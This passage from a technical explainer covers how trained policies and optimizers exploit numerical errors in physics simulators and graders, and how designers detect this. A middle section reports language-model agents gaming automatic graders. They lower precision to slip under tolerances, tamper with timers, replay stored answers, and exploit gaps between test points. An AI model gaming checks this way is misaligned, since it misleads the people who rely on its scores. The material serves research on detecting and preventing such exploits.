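This error meets every condition for exploitation. It occurs in every jump, it repeats exactly, players control it through their frame-rate setting, and higher jumps can reach places that lower ones can't. Server administrators can end the advantage with a setting called pmove_fixed, which calculates every player's movement at the same fixed interval. Everyone then gets the same rounding error, so their jump heights are equal but still wrong. OpenArena later added a setting that removes the error by keeping the fractions, but this made some jumps on old maps impossible.

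Other frame-rate effects may not come from rounding. Speed Demos Archive's *FPS = Fastest Possible Swimspeed?* reports that in the original Quake, top swimming speed rises from about 180 units per second at 10 frames per second to as much as 220 at high frame rates. It gives no cause, and a coarse timestep could produce this difference even with exact arithmetic.

Rounding errors can also accumulate without the player doing anything. In the Wii re-release of Super Mario 64, some platforms that should bob around a fixed height slowly drift upward because the rounding favours one direction. A player can exploit this by waiting for the platforms to rise.

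### Why robot simulators offer less to gain

Quake III's rounding changes the effect of gravity by about 6% because its velocities are whole numbers. A 32-bit simulator rounds far more finely. In a 5 ms step, gravity changes a falling foot's velocity by 0.049 m/s. If the foot is moving at between 1 and 2 m/s, rounding can change the result by at most 0.00000006 m/s. Even if every step rounded in the same direction, the effect of gravity would be wrong by about one part in 800,000.

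Position errors are also small. If a robot walks 40 metres in 4,000 physics steps and every update rounds its position forward by the largest possible amount, it gains less than 8 mm. The policy would gain more by slightly lengthening the robot's stride.

But some calculations magnify rounding errors. When an engine solves for contact forces, the relative error can grow by a factor of up to the condition number of the equations, which measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes. Large mass ratios raise this number. Le Lidec and colleagues placed a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, a mass ratio of a million, at which 32-bit arithmetic could leave the forces wrong by several percent. If the error consistently favoured certain postures, a policy could learn to exploit it, much as it could exploit the error from a solver that stops too early.

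A researcher could measure the effect of rounding by training a policy in 32-bit physics and then running it, unchanged, in 64-bit physics. It would be cleaner to compile one engine in both formats than to compare MuJoCo Warp with standard MuJoCo, because those two programs differ in more than their number format. The estimates above suggest that the return of an ordinary walking policy would hardly change, and that tasks where light robot fingers handle heavy tools would be more informative. A robot policy can't choose its own number format, unlike a language-model agent that writes GPU code and can lower the precision to make it run faster.

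### Precision far from the origin

The spacing between adjacent 32-bit floating-point positions grows from about 0.1 micrometres at 1 metre from the origin to about 1 mm at 10 km. An engine may have to subtract two large coordinates to find the gap between two bodies, so at 10 km it can register a 1 mm overlap that does not exist. If it clears this overlap in a single 4 ms step, it will push the bodies apart at 0.25 m/s.

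Rounding error affects each coordinate separately. A robot 10 km from the origin on flat ground still has a height close to zero, so the engine can accurately compute how far its feet sink into the ground. Errors are more likely to cause problems at walls, slopes and the joints between the robot's parts.

Players of the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program encountered this problem as phantom forces that disturbed their ships far from the origin. The usual remedy is a floating origin, in which the program regularly shifts the whole world to keep the ship, or whatever else matters most, near zero. Coordinates are most precise there. Distant objects then have less precise coordinates, but this matters less because the player isn't interacting with them.

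In most robot training, episodes are too short for a policy to move the robot far enough from the origin to benefit from rounding errors. Even at 10 km, neighbouring positions in 64-bit arithmetic are only about two trillionths of a metre apart.

Parallel training can start some robots far from the origin. Suppose a simulator arranges 4,096 copies of a robot on one floor, 4 metres apart in a square grid centred on the origin. The corner copies have coordinates of about 126 metres, where adjacent 32-bit positions are about 8 micrometres apart. With a 5 ms timestep, a part there moving slower than about 0.8 mm per second along one axis would freeze along that axis. But the policy doesn't control where its robot is placed in the grid and usually doesn't observe it, so it can't seek out the corners. Storing each robot's position relative to its own place in the grid would remove this difference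 in precision.

### The aircraft that stopped with zero force

In 1997, Robert Feldt used artificial evolution to breed programs to brake an aircraft landing on a runway (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets a new brake pressure for every 10 metres of cable that rolls out. A simulator then calculates the motion and the forces in timesteps of 62.5 ms. A program receives penalties for stopping the aircraft too late, loading the cable with more than 360 kilonewtons, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or overloading the aircraft's structure. A perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

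According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced programs that applied so much braking force that the force calculation overflowed. The simulator then sometimes treated the force as zero, which meant no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. As a result, a braking method that would have destroyed a real aircraft earned a perfect score.

In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) gives a different account, in which the programs returned "not a number" at a particular point in the simulation and the simulated aircraft met its goal without using any energy.

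The two accounts may describe the same fault. A floating-point number that overflows normally becomes infinite instead of rolling over to zero, and further calculation may turn it into "not a number". Checking whether "not a number" is larger than another number always gives "no". Suppose the simulator starts with a recorded maximum force of zero and replaces it whenever it calculates a larger one. An invalid force would never replace the zero or exceed the 360-kilonewton limit, so the program would get no penalty for force.

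Whole numbers can change sign when they overflow. Steuer (2012), in *broken snapvector inverts player speed*, reported that in ioquake3, a later version of the Quake III engine, a player who accelerated past 32,767 units per second ended up with a speed of −32,767. A powerful jump pad therefore threw players backward. The developers fixed this within three weeks.

Feldt's programs could easily produce enormous numbers. In half of the parameter settings in the 1998 experiment, they could use an exponential function, and e^710 exceeds the largest 64-bit floating-point number. A robot policy usually has much less freedom because designers limit its torques or target angles. It has to cause an overflow through the simulated physics, for example by building up extreme speed or forcing its parts into each other.

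The scores made Feldt suspicious. He had expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, and they differed greatly in how they braked the aircraft. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. All the programs in the population were soon using the exploit, so he easily found the fault by tracing one simulated landing. He fixed it, checked the simulator for other faults and restarted the experiment. In the results he published in 1998, the best of 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings.

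The case is strong evidence because Feldt identified the fault in the calculation and explained how it produced the score. In his 1998 paper, he warns that the simulator must be free of errors because the same simulator is used to evaluate every program.

### When a crash pays

An optimizer can benefit from a crash if the crash counts against its opponent. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves with an exponential function, so it could choose squares extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the chosen square, ran out of memory and crashed. Evolution kept this opening move because a crashed opponent forfeited the game.

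In robot training, a policy that causes a crash normally loses its own chance to earn more reward. The best-known example involves Half Cheetah, a flat, two-legged figure in MuJoCo that earns reward for running forward. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of a learning algorithm that plans its actions with a learned model of the simulator. Some agents learned to cartwheel continuously instead of running, and the cartwheels became so fast that the simulation overflowed.

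The best agents reached returns of about 50,000 over 1,000 actions. Since the reward is roughly the forward speed, they averaged about 50 m/s, compared with about 10 m/s for the returns of 10,000 typical of fast runners in the same experiments. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) quotes a MuJoCo warning of "Nan, Inf or huge value" in the simulated figure's acceleration and says the simulator could not handle its speed.

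This looks like Feldt's case, but here the agents earned their reward by moving fast, before the overflow stopped them. It is unclear whether accurate physics would allow such speeds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the overflow to the cartwheel's speed in their main text, but in a figure caption they blame a bug that lets the speed grow to infinity. The simulated body might have gained energy from integration errors as it spun fast, or the model might lack the air resistance and motor limits that would slow down a real machine. A smaller timestep would remove most of the energy gained from integration errors, but it would not make up for missing air resistance or motor limits.

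The cartwheel was also hard to reach, because an agent had to stumble and fall before it could learn to roll. One tuning method returned agents to an earlier state when their performance dropped sharply. In the experiments that tuned the planner, this method reliably produced fast runners but no cartwheels.

Whether an invalid number helps a policy depends largely on how the training software handles it. MuJoCo's checks reset the simulation, and a standard reset returns the robot to its reference pose with zero velocity. If the training code doesn't detect the reset, a robot that was about to fall is upright again and continues to earn reward. A policy could in principle learn to trigger these resets.

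Other training frameworks can end an episode when they find an invalid number and let the rest of the training continue. *NaN Guard*, the documentation for a debugging tool in the robot-learning framework mjlab, calls this option "a band-aid, not a cure". If grasping an object always produces invalid numbers, the episode ends before the policy can earn any reward for grasping, so it never learns to grasp.

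Ending the episode after a crash discourages crashes only if continuing would give the policy a higher expected score. Suppose a task subtracts one point per action until the robot reaches a goal, with a limit of 1,000 actions. A policy that never reaches the goal scores −1,000, while one that crashes the physics simulation after 50 actions scores −50. Training will favor the crash unless the designer adds a crash penalty of more than 950 points.

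A policy can influence some of the usual causes of a crash. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists large joint forces, a long timestep and severe self-collision as possible reasons for MuJoCo's warning. The designer sets the timestep, but a policy can produce the other two by swinging a limb violently or pressing the robot's parts together. It is therefore plausible that a policy could learn to cause crashes when the reward favours them, though Half Cheetah shows only that a policy can cause one while pursuing something else.

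### Fixed thresholds in geometry code

Collision code contains many comparisons with fixed numbers, including one in PhysX that matters for thin objects. A program might, for example, treat two surfaces as touching when they are less than 1 mm apart. A tiny movement across that threshold may then cause the engine to add or remove an entire contact force.

Such errors are easier to exploit than ordinary rounding because they are larger and repeat whenever the same shapes meet in the same position. A policy that can place an object to within a fraction of a millimetre can choose which side of the threshold to use. Whether it encounters the threshold depends on the objects in the task. A thin-walled box may trigger it constantly, while a large block on a flat floor may never trigger it.

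### Why differences between GPU runs act as noise

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the numbers that can be stored at that size are 8 apart and the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If the program subtracts first, the answer is 1. A graphics processor that adds contact forces in a different order each time can therefore get slightly different totals from identical inputs.

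If a difference of one ten-millionth grows tenfold every half second, it reaches 1 after three and a half seconds. By then, a robot may catch its balance in one run and fall in another. MuJoCo's documentation describes similar growth when the constraint solver starts from a different initial guess. The change has a negligible effect on the physics of a single step, but the resulting motions soon diverge.

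A policy can't reliably exploit rounding differences caused by the order in which the processor adds numbers, because it can't predict that order from its observations. Like other random jitter, these differences mostly average out in training. They can also discourage fragile exploits, since a trick that requires a foot to land within a billionth of a metre of a certain point will rarely work twice.

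Exploits that rely on larger errors still work despite small rounding differences. For example, if a contact correction throws a robot into the air whenever its foot is between 5 and 10 mm inside the floor, a difference in the seventh digit hardly matters.

The noise complicates diagnosis. A researcher who sees a strange jump in a training video may not be able to reproduce it from the same policy and starting state, and a small change in return after an engine fix may be due to chance. Running the policy many times before and after the fix gives a fairer comparison than replaying one episode. A deterministic engine such as standard MuJoCo can replay the exact motion if the researcher has saved the complete state, including the solver's starting guess.

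## Do language-model agents exploit numerical tolerances in automatic graders?

Yes, and the evidence is more direct than for robot policies. A language-model agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. In the cases below, it must produce either a fast program or a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of spheres. An automatic grader checks that the answer is correct to within a numerical tolerance, then scores its speed or size. A slightly wrong answer can outscore a correct one if its error is smaller than the tolerance or falls between the points that the grader tests. Agents can exploit this tolerance much as robot policies exploit solver error in a physics engine. But the agent's exploit is readable code, so a researcher can often find the line that raises the score.

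Some agents can also read the grader's code. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a grader selects the best. In one of the 67 problems tested, a program had to stack blocks so that the top one reached as far as possible past the edge of a table. The grader rejected any stack whose centre of mass came within a small constant, FLOAT_TOLERANCE, of the edge. The language model derived this rule from the grader's formulas, and its program placed every stack twice FLOAT_TOLERANCE short of the tipping point.

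This was not an exploit, because the tolerance made that check stricter. But the same grader let the upper blocks lean one tolerance too far over their support, and a program could have used that slack to reach slightly farther. An agent that can read the grader can calculate the slack, whereas a robot policy has to find it by trial and error.

### Faster answers from fewer digits

A GPU kernel is a program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. To test a new kernel, a grader runs it on the same inputs as a trusted reference and compares the outputs. They rarely match exactly, because a fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The grader would reject almost every good kernel if it didn't allow some difference, called a tolerance.

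The tolerance may also allow less precise arithmetic. Suppose a kernel multiplies 4,096 pairs of random numbers, each around 1 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, and adds the products. The sum is typically around 64. With 32-bit arithmetic, it is normally off by less than 0.0001. If the kernel first rounds the inputs to 16-bit numbers, which have about three decimal digits, the sum is typically off by about 0.02. Both kernels pass with a tolerance of 0.1, but only the 32-bit one passes with a tolerance of 0.001. If the score is based on speed, the 16-bit kernel scores higher, because graphics processors multiply shorter numbers faster.

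Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, counted how often agents took this shortcut. Their benchmark, from NVIDIA, contains 235 kernel-writing problems drawn from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for speed of light, an engineering term for the shortest time the hardware allows. The score for a correct kernel is

S = (T(base) − T(SOL)) / ((T − T(SOL)) + (T(base) − T(SOL)))

where T is the kernel's running time, T(base) is the time of a good existing solution, and T(SOL) is the hardware limit. If the existing solution takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5 and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. A kernel that fails the correctness check scores zero.

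Lin and colleagues ran agents on all the problems and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for gaming the grader. The most common method was lower precision, used in 259 kernels (6.4% of all submissions). A typical example calculated in 16 bits and then converted the result to the required 32-bit format. Most of the other rejected submissions used tricks unrelated to numerical error, such as tampering with the timer or replaying a stored answer.

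The agents worked in rounds and in later rounds could build on solutions that the grader had already accepted, so the 6.4% is not a rate for independent attempts. The count combines findings from automatic checks and from a language model that read the code. Some of the 259 kernels may have failed the numerical comparison, in which case the tolerance had already blocked them.

The main defence is a tighter tolerance, set separately for each workload. For the 16-bit and 32-bit problems, Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and multiply this by 1.25. If the reference needs 0.0001, the limit becomes 0.000125, and the 16-bit kernel's error of 0.02 is 160 times the limit. The grader also applies a relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the output, and requires a set share of values to match. A margin of only 25% leaves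 an agent little room to save work, but it could also reject a legitimate kernel that rounds less favourably than the reference.

Lower precision is sometimes legitimate, because many AI models already run on 16-bit numbers and some 32-bit calculations do not need all of their digits. Lin and colleagues therefore permit it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Whether the shortcut counts as an exploit depends on how much accuracy the user needs. If the tolerance allows more error than the user can accept, the agent can follow the rule and still deliver a kernel too inaccurate to use.

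A single fixed tolerance can be too strict for some outputs and too loose for others. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 by reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted a kernel if every output value was within 0.001 of the reference. This is strict for a sum of about 64, where a kernel using 16-bit inputs would usually fail, but very loose for small outputs. Softmax, a common step in language models, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. With 100,000 entries, the average share is 0.00001, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass as long as every true share was below 0.001. The grader in SOL-ExecBench has a separate rule against all-zero outputs.

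The reward in this training favoured speed. Its formula gave a correct kernel 0.55 if it was as fast as the standard compiler's and 0.77 if it was twice as fast. Yet the six kinds of hack that Tehrani and colleagues list are all non-numerical, such as calling the existing routine instead of writing a new one. The model may rarely have lowered the precision, but the list can't show how often it did, because a lower-precision kernel that stayed within the 0.001 tolerance would have counted as correct.

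### Gaps between test points

Mathematical constraints often have to hold at infinitely many points, and a grader can test only some of them. Suppose an agent must find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative, and its score rises as the function's average falls. The best valid answer is zero everywhere. The grader tests 100 evenly spaced points: 0.005, 0.015, and so on up to 0.995. The function

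f(x) = −A · cos²(100πx)

is zero at every one of them. Between them it falls to −A, and its average is −A/2. The agent can choose a huge A, so the score has practically no limit. Rounding makes the computed values at the test points very slightly negative, but an ordinary tolerance would accept them.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited graders that checked a global condition, such as positivity, only at discrete points. AlphaEvolve searches very widely, which makes such gaps easier to find. In its usual mode, each program the language model writes is a search method that may try millions of candidates before returning the best one.

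Their clearest example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The question is how few triangles a graph can contain when it has a given share of all possible edges. Razborov has already proved the answer, which is a curve. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, as lists of numbers, without being told what the problem was. The grader plotted each graph's triangle density against its edge density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a small area under the lines.

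The true curve of minimum triangle density against edge density bulges upward between certain edge densities, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it. At an edge density of 1/2, the minimum triangle density is 0, and at 2/3 it is 2/9. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.119, so no graph can reach the line there. AlphaEvolve placed its points to make the area between the lines and the curve as large as possible. Every graph it supplied was valid, but its total score was better than the true curve allows.

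Georgiev and colleagues repaired the grader using the fact that, as the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls and rises at most three times as fast. From each point, the new grader draws a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and it uses the lowest of these lines at each density. With only the two graphs above, this gives 0.222 at the halfway point, which is much too high. But the method never gives a value that is too low, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by supplying better graphs. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

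In another problem, AlphaEvolve could submit any function, and the grader estimated its integrals from samples. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that the grader integrated wrongly, which produced impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. A program can integrate these by adding up the steps, so there are no gaps between samples to exploit.

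The researchers could recognise both exploits because mathematicians had already proved limits that the scores exceeded. Lin and colleagues similarly inspect any kernel that appears to run faster than the hardware allows. On an open problem with no known limit, researchers could mistake an inflated score for a discovery.

### Checks that cover the gaps

Adding more test points helps only if the agent can't adapt to them. A grader with 200 evenly spaced points would catch the function above, but a version with cos²(200πx) would pass. Random points that change with every test prevent this, though they can miss a narrow dip. If a function is negative on 5% of the interval, 100 random points all miss that part about 0.6% of the time. Out of 1,000 such functions, about six will pass, and a search that keeps the highest scorer will favour them. Retesting the winner on new points would catch most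 of these false passes.

In the example, every x lies within 0.005 of a test point. If the slope of f is never steeper than L, f can fall by at most 0.005 · L from the nearest test point to x. A grader can therefore guarantee that f is never negative by requiring it to be at least 0.005 · L at every test point. With A = 0.01, the cheating function has a maximum slope of about 3.14, so the required margin is about 0.016. The function fails because it is zero at the test points. Valid functions that touch zero also fail unless the agent raises them slightly. Using ten times as many test points would reduce the margin to about 0.0016.

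Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, rounding the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. For example, f(x) = x² − x + 0.3 has a true minimum of 0.05. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, x² lies between 0.16 and 0.36 and −x lies between −0.6 and −0.4, so the calculation places f between −0.14 and 0.26, which is too wide a range to show whether f is always positive. For x between 0.49 and 0.50, the range is 0.0401 to 0.06, which proves that f is positive there. A hundred pieces of this width are enough to prove it for an interval of length 1.

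Georgiev and colleagues also built safeguards into individual problems:

| Problem | Possible numerical error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Make seven infinite cylinders all touch one another | Near-parallel cylinders can exploit inaccurate arithmetic | Every contact must lie inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| Place points and lines so that many points lie on lines | Rounding can decide whether a point lies on a line | Points have whole-number coordinates, and lines have rational slopes and intercepts |
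| Place points without forming certain convex polygons | Three points may lie almost on one line | Nearly flat triangles and nearly identical points score minus infinity |
| Control the size of a polynomial on a circle | Extreme values may fall between test points | A finer set of points tests the final answers |
| Find the largest solid that can pass through a bent corridor | Errors build up over thousands of geometric cuts | Only small cells that stay entirely inside the corridor count towards the proven volume |

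With the last safeguard, Georgiev and colleagues can guarantee a volume of only 1.81 for their best solid, although they estimate it at 1.84. The guaranteed volume still exceeds the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

A small remaining error is harmless if a theorem guarantees an exact solution nearby. AlphaEvolve raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. A mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one if its overlap measure was below 10⁻²⁰. For spherical designs, which are sets of points that represent the average over a whole sphere, the grader accepted errors below 10⁻⁸. Georgiev and colleagues call those results candidates and leave it to future work to prove that exact solutions exist nearby.

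Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but it is slow. A practical compromise is to search with floating-point numbers and verify the final answer with fractions. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used this approach in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026). Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and they lowered the best proven upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The improvement is only about 0.00016, so even a small numerical error could matter.

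The proof needs parameters that satisfy an inequality, and Dupont and colleagues searched for nearly 7 million of them with an optimization program that AlphaEvolve had refined. They then rounded the parameters to fractions and recalculated every derived quantity. Logarithms are generally not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction that makes the inequality slightly harder to satisfy. For example, the inequality requires a certain total to be at least 8 · log₂ 7. Since log₂ 7 is about 2.8073549, a program can use 2.807355 instead, and any total that passes this test also passes the original.

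The largest entropy that a distribution can have under certain constraints has no direct formula. Dupont and colleagues prove that if an approximate solution has entropy H and a measured error of at most ε, the true maximum is at most H + 2ε. Using this upper limit in place of the true maximum can only weaken the final result, so a numerical error in the search could reduce their improvement but could not produce a false bound.

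## How can a designer tell that a policy is exploiting an artifact?

A robot policy is a neural network, so a designer can't look for the line that exploits the grader, as they could in a language-model agent's code. They have to infer an exploit from the robot's behaviour, which takes evidence that the simulation contains a numerical artifact and that the return falls without it. Watching videos, logging contacts and adding up energy can reveal an artifact with fairly little effort. To show that the return depends on it, the designer has to run the policy again with something changed.

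### Watching rollouts

The highest-scoring rollouts (runs of the policy in the simulator) deserve the closest look, because an exploit raises the score. Possible signs of an exploit include objects that speed up with nothing pushing them, body parts that sink into each other, and fast trembling that moves the robot forward.

Many artifacts happen too fast for video to show. At 30 frames per second, eight physics steps of 4 ms fit between two frames. The faulty contacts that Zhou and colleagues studied launch an object within a single physics step, so a video shows the object flying but not what launched it. A viewer will also overlook an exploit that makes an ordinary gait slightly faster.

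Automatic video checks do not yet detect physics failures reliably. For *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 video game clips, half of which show a physics failure. The best detector, built on the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified 69.2% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, tested whether six models that can interpret images could detect overlapping objects in still frames from a game. They produced the overlaps by switching off collisions for some objects. The most accurate model, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash, caught 82% of the frames with an overlap, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 39% of normal frames. If only one frame in 100 contained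 an overlap, about 2% of its flags would be correct. Many false alarms occurred when a character stood close to a wall without touching it. Newer models may do better, though some of these frames are hard for people to judge too.

### Logging overlap and contact force

A log should contain the deepest overlap, the largest contact force and the speed of each object at every physics step. Logging once per control step would skip most of the contacts that matter.

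The depth of a real overlap can grow only as fast as the bodies move. If a foot lands at 1 m/s with a 5 ms timestep, it moves 5 mm per step, so a first reading of 15 mm suggests a false contact. Zhou and colleagues applied this check to 832 suspicious events in RoboLab, a benchmark that runs on PhysX. In 60 of them, the reported depth exceeded the bodies' movement by more than 2 mm. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, they reviewed flagged episodes by eye. They found a real artifact in 15 of the 18 episodes where the depth grew faster than the bodies moved, and in 8 of the 62 where the overlap was shallower than 3 mm.

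Average contact force is easier to interpret than peak force, which is larger for the same landing when the timestep is smaller. Over many complete strides on level ground, the average upward force on a walking robot must equal its weight, which is 294 newtons for a 30 kg robot. If the logged contacts supply only 250 newtons on average, another force in the simulation is holding the robot up.

A designer can also look for changes during training. If the deepest overlap grows from 4 to 15 mm while the return climbs, the policy may be learning to use the overlap, although a faster gait could also deepen it by landing harder. Designers can use logs to diagnose crashes too. Frizza traced his to self-intersection and a squeezed cube by examining the 100 timesteps before each one.

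How deeply simulated objects overlap is not a reliable sign of an artifact by itself. Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that flagged the episodes with the deepest overlaps among 4,800 RoboLab episodes. Only 13% of the episodes it flagged were real artifacts, and it caught 34% of all artifacts. Soft contacts overlap by design, and some errors, such as friction that is too weak, need not produce a deep overlap.

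### The energy audit

An energy audit checks whether the robot and the objects around it have gained more energy than the motors and outside forces supplied:

E(created) = ΔE − W(motors) − W(outside)

Here ΔE is the change in the model's kinetic, gravitational and spring energy. W(motors) is the work done by the motors, torque times the angle turned, summed over all physics steps. W(outside) covers anything else that adds energy, such as a moving platform. Friction, damping and collisions only remove energy, so E(created) should be zero or negative.

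In the episode that Zhou and colleagues recorded, the 10-gram can gained 2.4 joules when PhysX threw it out of its basket. That energy was enough to send the can about 24 metres straight up, and none of it came from the robot.

A total for the whole episode can hide such gains. If friction removes 60 joules and contact corrections add 40, the audit gives −20 joules, which looks normal. The designer should therefore also audit each contact separately. For a foot landing on a fixed floor, this means multiplying the floor's force by the foot's velocity and the time step h at every step, then adding up the results from touchdown to lift-off. Using the average of the velocities before and after each step makes the work match the change in kinetic energy exactly. A springy contact can return energy it absorbed earlier in the landing, but the total should not be positive.

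The audit also needs a threshold, because the integrator introduces small energy errors even without contact. With semi-implicit Euler and a 5 ms time step, a freely falling object loses 0.24 joules per kilogram every second. The designer can measure this background error by dropping an object in an empty scene. For scenes that should conserve energy or momentum, *PhysCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulation code written by language models, allows an error of 5%. For a walking robot, the designer could compare the created energy with the motors' work. If the motors do 200 joules of work in an episode, 2 created joules hardly matter, but 40 could explain much of the robot's speed.

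The audit cannot detect exploits that gain something other than energy. For example, a policy in Bullet learned to push a cylinder through the wall of its container, which gained it space. An integrator that damps a shaking arm makes E(created) more negative, which looks like friction. To detect this, the designer must also account for the model's intended friction and damping, and look for energy loss that neither explains.

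### Why single trajectories cannot be compared

The remaining tests change the simulation and run the policy again. Even rounding differences between GPU runs can grow until the robot falls in one run but not in another, and collisions speed up this growth. The designer therefore cannot rely only on whether the robot ends up in the same place.

Suppose a ball with a radius of 5 cm hits a fixed ball of the same size almost head-on and bounces off. If it arrives 0.001 mm further to the left, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and after travelling half a metre it is about 0.01 mm from its original path. Five such collisions turn a difference of 0.001 mm into about 10 cm. Halving the timestep creates a much larger initial difference. In the falling-foot example, simulating a tenth of a second of free fall with timesteps of 5 ms and 2.5 ms gives final heights that differ by more than a millimetre.

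Zhou and colleagues saw individual outcomes change in this way. They ran LingBot-VA, a policy for a two-armed robot, three times on the task of placing a can in a basket. The totals were similar, with 23, 24 and 20 successes in 30 episodes, but 15 of the 37 starting scenes led to success in some runs and failure in others. Part of the variation arose because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. But when they replayed recorded actions with one physics setting changed from the first step, even failures without an artifact turned into successes.

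The designer should therefore compare distributions of returns over many episodes. If returns have a standard deviation of s and each version of the simulation runs n episodes, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s · √(2/n)

With s = 150 and n = 200, this is 15 points, so a drop of 100 points is very unlikely to be chance.

A rare exploit can be hard to see in the average return. Suppose a policy's return is 900 in most episodes, but in every tenth episode it triggers an artifact that adds another 1,000. Removing the artifact lowers the average from 1,000 to 900 but leaves the median at 900. A histogram would show the small group of returns at 1,900 disappearing.

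### The timestep refinement test

The designer reruns the frozen policy at smaller timesteps while keeping the control step the same. In this invented example, the control step is 20 ms, each average covers 200 episodes, and the standard deviation is again 150.

| Timestep | Physics steps per action | Sound policy | Exploiting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 5 ms | 4 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| h/2 = 2.5 ms | 8 | 980 | 700 |
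| h/4 = 1.25 ms | 16 | 970 | 450 |

When the timestep is reduced from 5 to 1.25 ms, the sound policy's score drops by 30 points, which is only two standard errors, while the exploiting policy's score drops by 750. The exploiting policy scores higher than the sound one at 5 ms, so training at that timestep would favour it.

The exploiting policy loses 500 points when the timestep h is first halved and 250 when it is halved again, as expected if its extra return is proportional to h. If the losses kept halving, its return would approach 200, so about 1,000 of its original 1,200 points depend on the timestep. By the same calculation, the sound policy's return would approach 960.

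Some exploits instead stop abruptly as the timestep shrinks. For example, a small part moving at 1 m/s can skip through a 4 mm plate with a 5 ms timestep but not with a 2.5 ms one. The return might then be 1,200 at 5 ms, 300 at 2.5 ms and still 300 at a smaller timestep.

If the return drops sharply when the simulator uses a smaller timestep, the policy may only be fragile. The designer can check this by changing the robot's mass by 2% and seeing whether the return falls as far. If the change in mass hardly affects the return, and the energy created by numerical error shrinks along with the return at smaller timesteps, exploitation is much more likely. Contact settings and reward terms that depend on the timestep must stay comparable across the timesteps tested.

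The refinement test can fail when an error does not come from the timestep. If a geometry routine reports a false overlap of 20 mm, a smaller timestep does not remove it. An engine that clears the whole overlap in one step pushes the bodies apart at 5 m/s with a 4 ms step and at 10 m/s with a 2 ms step. A policy that exploits this push could therefore get a higher return at the smaller timestep, so a large rise is as suspicious as a large fall. The designer can test other settings in the same way, for example by doubling the number of solver iterations.

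### The sim-to-sim test

The sim-to-sim test runs the frozen policy in a different physics engine, with the same masses, motor limits, friction coefficients and control step. It can expose errors that refinement doesn't remove, such as a faulty collision routine. A sharp drop in return suggests that the policy was exploiting an artifact of the first engine, especially if other policies work in both.

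A drop in performance in a second engine does not show which engine is wrong. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PhyFu*, considered comparing engines to find bugs but decided against it. Engines may use different physical models, and even when they use the same model, one integrator may damp the motion while another preserves its energy. A sound policy can therefore fail in the second engine because it never learned to handle that engine's contacts.

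A reference policy that already works, like the one Singh used to check the MuJoCo model of ANYmal D, helps distinguish these explanations. Without one, the designer can train a new policy in the second engine. If the new policy gets a high return, the task is at least possible under that engine's physics.

A designer can also identify an artifact by checking whether motion exceeds a physical limit. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes in PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees bodies never overlap at the end of a step. The scenes contain no robot, so nothing should move much faster than free fall allows. When a heavy cube landed on a light one in PhysX, the cubes overlapped by 32 mm and the light one shot away at 63 m/s, almost five times the free-fall limit. The other two engines stayed within the limit in every scene.

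Two engines can also share an error. If both replace a foot with its convex hull, a policy that relies on the filled-in arch will do well in both. A good result in the second engine shows only that the return does not depend on something peculiar to the first, so the policy may still fail on a real robot.

### How SimuGuard traces an artifact

Zhou and colleagues' tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step of a benchmark run, flags suspicious motion, and replays the episode with one setting changed. The most detailed results come from RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on PhysX with 4 ms physics steps.

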